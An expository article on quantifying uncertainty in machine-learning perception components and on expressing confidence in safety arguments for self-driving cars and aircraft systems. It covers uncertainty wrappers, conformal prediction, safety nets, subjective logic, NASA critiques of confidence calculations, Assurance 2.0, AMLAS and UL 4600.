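Uncertainty wrappers, which Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach of Fraunhofer proposed in 2019, estimate a network's error probability from outside. They leave the network unchanged and work with any type of model, as *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) explains. They distinguish three sources of uncertainty:

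- model fit, meaning the errors that remain under good conditions
- input quality, which depends on factors such as rain or darkness
- scope compliance, meaning whether the network is operating where its developers intended

A decision tree sorts situations by their quality factors, and each leaf (end point) of the tree has its own error estimate. A separate model estimates the probability that the network is outside its scope. For a network that recognizes traffic signs, this model could compare the car's satellite position with the region whose signs the network was trained on.

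*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) defines a "dependable" estimate as an upper bound on the probability of a wrong output, at a stated confidence level. Suppose 2,000 independent test images belong to the decision tree's leaf for rain at night, and the detector is wrong on 10 of them. The observed error rate is 0.5%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.85%. If the car also has a 1% chance of being outside the intended scope, and the developer counts every output there as wrong, the estimate rises to about 1.8%.

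Input quality resembles aleatoric uncertainty, and scope compliance resembles epistemic uncertainty. But the numbers come from counted errors, so an assessor can check them without knowing how the network works. Having less data also raises the upper bound on the error rate. A leaf with only 20 images and no errors has an upper bound of 14%, whereas an ensemble might give high confidence in the same conditions.

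The main weakness is that every image in a leaf receives the same estimate. The costumed pedestrian on a sunny day would get the low value for sunny days, unless the developer had thought of costumes as a factor. The estimates can also jump when conditions cross a boundary in the tree, such as when the rain gets slightly heavier. The 2022 study investigates ways to soften these jumps.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

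*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names conformal prediction as another external method that can give statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction produces a range or set of answers that contains the true answer with a chosen probability.

For the runway detector, the developer could take 999 labelled images not used in training and measure how many pixels separate the predicted edge from the true one in each. If the target is 99%, the developer sorts the errors and takes the 990th smallest, say 11 pixels. For each new image, the system reports the predicted edge plus or minus 11 pixels. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 990, and therefore within 11 pixels, is 99%. In general, with n images and an allowed error probability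 α, the developer takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A fixed margin is the same for every image, so it does not show which images are difficult. The developer can instead divide each error by the network's predicted standard deviation before sorting. The margin then widens in haze, and the aircraft can reject the output when the range is too wide for a safe landing. The guarantee holds even if the predicted standard deviation is inaccurate, although the ranges may then be too wide to be useful.

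The guarantee, however, requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new camera or the first snow of winter breaks this condition. So does taking all 999 calibration images from five landings, because images from the same landing resemble one another.

Like the bounds on the generalisation gap, the guarantee applies only on average over all images, so it could hold even if the range failed to contain the true edge on every snow-covered runway. The developer can calibrate separately for snow, but this requires at least 99 independent snow images for a 99% guarantee, and the aircraft must be able to recognise snow.

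Guaranteeing a very small error probability requires as much data as direct testing does. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases to guarantee an error probability of α, so a guarantee of 10⁻⁵ per landing would take at least 99,999 independent landings.

For a pedestrian detector, the method outputs a set of answers. When the set contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the car should act as if someone is there. If the developer calibrates on pedestrians alone, the method can limit the share of pedestrians whose set omits "pedestrian", but people in unfamiliar costumes could still make up much of that share.

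### Safety nets

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a safety net as a lookup table that stores the correct answer for every input a network gets wrong. At run time, the software checks the table first, without estimating uncertainty. If the input is there, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it uses the network.

The study applies the idea to simplified versions of two aircraft collision avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. A large table already contains the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a fixed grid. The networks only compress this table, because the original needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory and current flight computers have a few hundred megabytes. The researchers trained the networks on the complete table and then tested them on every entry.

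The networks gave the correct advice for 99.65% of the inputs in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. The safety nets store the remaining inputs, roughly 800,000 for the vertical system. The networks and the safety-net tables together take up 4.8 mebibytes for the horizontal system and 223 mebibytes for the vertical one. Producing an answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the aircraft needs a new answer about once a second.

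At the grid points, this method catches every network error, raises no false alarms, and supplies the right answer instead of a warning. A poor network only makes the table larger. But the real aircraft may be between grid points. The software then uses the nearest point, and the guarantee does not show that the advice is right for the aircraft's actual position. The horizontal model also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that a grid for the full horizontal system would be about 10,000 times larger.

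A pedestrian detector cannot have a safety net of this kind, because no table lists the correct answer for every possible camera image. The developer could store the images the detector got wrong in testing, but the car will never receive exactly the same image again. Deciding whether a new image is similar enough to a stored failure would require another learned component, which would also make errors.

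## How should doubt about the safety argument itself be expressed?

Suppose a manufacturer claims that a run-time monitor catches at least 90% of the pedestrians its detector misses, and reports as evidence that the monitor flagged 188 of 200 unfamiliar test images. An assessor has to judge whether the test, the data and the reasoning support the claim. The assessor's doubt about this differs from a model's uncertainty, which concerns what a single image shows. Ten networks could agree about every image, and the assessor could still have good reason to reject the test.

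Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call the assessor's doubt "assurance uncertainty". They define it as a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. It can concern the evidence, the reasoning, the choice of main claim, or whether the argument will still hold in a few years.

They also describe an "assurance gap", the difference between the failure rate that developers estimate and the rate that occurs on the road. The estimate usually gives every test sample equal weight, although some situations are far more common than others. Developers also tend to measure a substitute, such as robustness to image noise, because they often cannot directly measure whether the detector meets its safety requirement.

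### Levels and severity

Burton and Herd grade assurance uncertainty with a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. The table applies its first four levels to the monitor.

| Level | What the doubt concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | The monitor flags one snowy image but not another that looks much the same |
| 2 | How precisely the evidence supports a number | The monitor flagged 94% of 200 images, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is above 90% |
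| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | All 200 images may come from one city |
| 4 | Whether the developers understand how causes and effects are connected | The detector may miss people for reasons that have nothing to do with unfamiliar images |

Engineers can express doubt at levels 1 and 2 with a variance or a confidence interval. At level 3 they may have to use subjective probabilities, and at level 4 they rely mostly on qualitative judgement.

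A separate scale, from the philosophers Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler, rates how severe the doubt is at each level. Uncertainty is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement, and severe if there is only enough for a partial or imprecise one. If no judgement is possible, the scale classes it as ignorance. Burton and Herd treat severe uncertainty or ignorance at level 4 as a form of ontological uncertainty.

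An argument deserves high confidence under this definition only if its uncertainty is mild at all four levels. The monitor's confidence interval shows that uncertainty is mild at level 2, but not whether it is mild at levels 3 and 4. The scheme is useful because it keeps assessors from mistaking a narrow interval for a strong argument. Its weakness is that assessors must use judgement to separate mild from severe uncertainty, so two of them could rate the same test differently.

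### How one claim can fail

Safety arguments often take the form of a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links claims to the evidence and assumptions behind them. In 2011, Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed that developers justify three kinds of assertion in such a diagram: the context, the evidence (which GSN calls a "solution") and the inference. Burton and Herd apply this to an argument for a pedestrian detector, including the claim that out-of-distribution detection makes up for the network's weaknesses. The manufacturer's claim about its monitor can fail because of a problem with its context, its evidence or its inference.

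The context includes the definition of a familiar image. If the developer defines familiarity by weather, brightness and type of road, a pedestrian in a carnival costume on a sunny street counts as familiar, but the test contains no such pedestrian. Burton and Herd trace this problem to an incomplete understanding of what a pedestrian is, which no amount of testing within the definition will correct.

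The evidence can fail because unfamiliar images are rare, so a developer may have to make them, for instance by adding artificial snow to ordinary photographs. Burton and Herd recommend dedicated tests of this kind but warn that synthetic data may not match real conditions. The monitor might be reacting to traces left by the editing software, in which case the 94% would not carry over to real snow.

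The inference is the step from "the monitor flags unfamiliar images" to "the monitor catches missed pedestrians". It holds only if unfamiliar images cause most of the misses. Burton and Herd consider this hard to show because developers know too little about why a network fails. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, standard methods for recognising unfamiliar images were little help in finding people the network had missed, which supports this doubt.

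Most of the proposed remedies simplify the problem. A manufacturer could require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that nobody has to define a pedestrian. The manufacturer could restrict the ODD at first and relax the restrictions as evidence from the road accumulates. It could also run targeted experiments to find out how often unfamiliar inputs cause errors.

Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible if either the task or the system is well understood. They consider one "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies" when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. A deep network that detects pedestrians in unrestricted city traffic seems to be such a case. They base their conclusion on an analysis of a typical argument, and leave applying the framework to a range of real cases for later work.

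### Confidence in words and in numbers

Hawkins and colleagues express confidence qualitatively. Alongside the safety argument, the developer writes a confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe each assertion, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are tolerable. For the 200 images, a remaining doubt might be that only three show snow, and the explanation might be that the car will not drive itself in snow. The assessor can examine each doubt separately but has no overall figure to compare with a threshold.

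Other researchers calculate confidence in a safety argument with a Bayesian network, in which every claim has a probability of being true and software computes the probability of the main claim from those below it. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a version by Hobbs and Lloyd. The engineer states a degree of belief in each piece of evidence and how far belief in a claim should fall if one of its supports is false. The engineer also sets a "leakage", which can represent the chance that the claim is false even though all its supports are true.

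A single probability cannot show how much evidence is missing. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor show this by leaving some belief uncommitted. If an assessor assigns 0.7 to a claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, the remaining 0.2 supports neither. Belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, 1 minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9.

Subjective logic expresses the same idea as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it,

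belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is a prior weight, often set to 2. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains that a higher W means more evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty. Evidential networks use the same formula, with the number of classes as W. The network learns to output the amount of evidence, but in a safety argument an assessor has to supply it.

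Suppose the manufacturer's claim depends on two statements: that the test images match what cars encounter on the road, and that unfamiliar images cause most misses. To check the first, the assessor compares the test set with fleet recordings on 38 conditions, such as the share of images taken at night. The test set matches the recordings on 36 of them.

| Statement | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Where the numbers come from |
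|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images match the road | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 36 checks for, 2 against, W = 2 |
| Unfamiliar images cause most misses | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | The assessor's judgement |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.145 | 0.315 | Calculation |

If the two statements are independent, belief in both is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. Disbelief is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145, because the pair is false if either statement is false. The remaining 0.315 is uncertainty.

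The result looks more objective than it is. Setting W to 10 would lower the belief that the test images match the road from 0.90 to 0.75, with the same 38 checks. The 0.60 is not based on a measurement, and another assessor might choose 0.80. The disbelief of 0.05 also does not show which two conditions failed. If they were rain and dusk, the developer should investigate them whatever the total.

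### Counterexamples from NASA

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA made a systematic case against such calculations in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). A journal published a shorter version in 2017. They examined 12 techniques: five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one uses weighted averages. They first reproduced each technique's published example where they could. They then altered the example, keeping the original weights and rules as far as possible, and looked for implausible results.

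They found such results for 9 of the 12. Two of the others had no worked example to reproduce, and the last had an example that did not allow a plausible variant, so these three did not pass a test either.

In six techniques, good evidence could hide missing or contrary evidence. One Dempster-Shafer example has 21 hazards, each with its own evidence. When Graydon and Holloway reversed the evidence for one hazard, support for the claim that it was controlled fell from 0.80 to 0.05, but support for the claim that the whole system is safe fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. An assessor who looked only at the total could approve the system despite strong evidence that one hazard is uncontrolled.

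They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. Support for the main claim dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence about it had not changed. Three techniques were sensitive in this way to how engineers happen to count hazards.

A Bayesian network gave an equally strange result. When confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

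Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques works in practice. One team had tested its method on 31 students, but had used the same data to set the method's parameters. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it would. Few of the proposals explain how to use the result, so an assessor who calculates 80% confidence does not know whether that is enough to approve a system.

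The counterexamples show that the techniques can fail, but they don't establish how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still be better than the alternatives on average, but say its proponents must show this. That is reasonable, because the number a technique produces might help to justify allowing a car on the road.

### Assurance 2.0 and the defenders' reply

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method, defend a more limited use of numbers. An argument receives a confidence figure only after it passes two checks. Engineers first look for defeaters, specific reasons the argument might be wrong. One defeater for the monitor would be that most missed pedestrians appear in ordinary scenes. The engineers must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. They then check that every claim follows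 logically from the claims below it. Each step can have a side claim, which states the conditions under which the reasoning is valid.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat confidence as an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true. They combine lines of evidence differently depending on how those lines are related. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply (5% × 10% = 0.5%) and confidence rises to 99.5%. If the assessor has only 90% confidence in the side claim that they are independent enough, the result falls to just under 90%.

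If one line of evidence covers only concerns that the other already covers, confidence stays at the higher of the two figures, 95%. This matters for learned components. If engineers derived a pedestrian detector's road tests and simulations from the same list of scenarios, neither will include a pedestrian missing from the list, even though the two may look like separate evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that engineers could put aleatoric uncertainty inside a claim, for example "the camera fails less than once in 100,000 hours", and express epistemic uncertainty as their confidence that the claim is true. This requires no ensemble, because people make both judgements about the system as a whole.

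They give a formula for how doubt about an argument affects the estimated risk R:

R = P × R(right) + (1 − P) × R(wrong)

P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R(right) is the risk if it is, and R(wrong) is the risk if it is not. Suppose the claimed rate for a car is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the assessor is 90% confident in the argument for it, and the rate could be 10⁻⁴ if the argument is wrong. The overall estimate is then about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Even with 99.9% confidence, the estimate would be twice the claimed rate. R(wrong) is a guess, but the example shows why a very low claimed failure rate means little without strong confidence in the argument behind it.

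They answer the NASA counterexamples by saying that the methods concerned try to judge logic and strength at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor would not accept a claim about a hazard when the evidence contradicts it, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated overall confidence. An argument with 0.1% confidence in its list of hazards would fail for the same reason. If confidence in the list were 85%, their method would multiply this by the 90% confidence in the other claims to give 76.5%.

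Bloomfield and Rushby call the example with relabelled hazards contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally and confidence in each part would change with the division. Their own formula for separate hazards gives a stronger answer, because it weights each hazard by its share of the risk. If engineers split a hazard into ten parts and divide its weight among them, the total does not change.

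The reply works against the extreme cases, but it still leaves people with the hardest decision. They must decide whether "unfamiliar images cause most misses" is true before calculating anything, and a claim that an assessor would believe with 60% confidence is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly false. The reply also doesn't provide the trials that critics demanded, which would show that assessors who use the method make better decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the figure as a supplement, for comparing arguments or deciding where more evidence would help most, which is easier to defend than using it as a pass mark.

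They also point out that words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, an assessment gave it a "fair chance", which people interpreted in different ways. But they cite the Challenger disaster as a case where managers trusted a numerical risk estimate over their engineers' concerns.

### The effort of calculating confidence

Graydon and Holloway doubted that assessors could apply some of the techniques to a full-sized argument, which may contain thousands of pieces of evidence and steps of reasoning. Diemert and Weber tried to estimate the effort by counting the decisions that three methods require. They modelled an argument as a regular tree and chose its proportions to fit six published arguments. One of the methods, Certus, is their own, and lets assessors describe their belief in words such as "high" or "skeptical". The table gives the results for an argument of 357 claims and pieces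 of evidence, close to the average size of the six published ones.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

The average case assumes that default settings are good enough for four out of five steps. No assessor took part, and Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition, allowing five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about reasoning. The evidence decisions account for most of the hours. The Dempster-Shafer method takes about twice as long mainly because it requires two five-minute decisions for each piece of evidence. If the second decision took only a few seconds, most of the difference would disappear.

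Even 26 hours is little compared with the work of developing a pedestrian detector, although some of that time would be needed again whenever retraining changed the evidence. If these estimates are roughly right, the lack of evidence that the methods give accurate results is a stronger objection than the effort they take.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

Two widely cited documents describe what a safety argument for such a system should contain. One is AMLAS, guidance from researchers at the University of York on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and add it to an argument in GSN. Burton and Herd note that AMLAS emphasizes repeating the process with many stakeholders and judging the component's safety only within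 the wider system and its conditions of use.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists the new types of evidence that such an argument needs: data quality assessments, robustness evaluations, and performance figures under diverse conditions. The list does not include a model's uncertainty estimates. The paper also criticises AMLAS for relying on manual work and for focusing on development while giving less help with components that keep learning in service.

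UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, including self-driving cars, and is built around a safety case. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid under the standard if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support the evidence. A developer could therefore cite an uncertainty estimate but, as with any other evidence, would need data to show that it is accurate, such as calibration results for night and rain.

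Burton and Herd assembled an argument structure from earlier work, including AMLAS, that gives such estimates more specific roles. In it, reliable uncertainty estimation is a design measure that can help a system handle the network's remaining errors, and high uncertainty is a possible trigger for a fallback during operation. In both roles the estimate is part of the product, and the developer needs separate evidence that it works. For the manufacturer's monitor, that evidence would be the share of the network's missed pedestrians that the monitor catches in conditions that match the road, which the 200 unfamiliar images do not provide.
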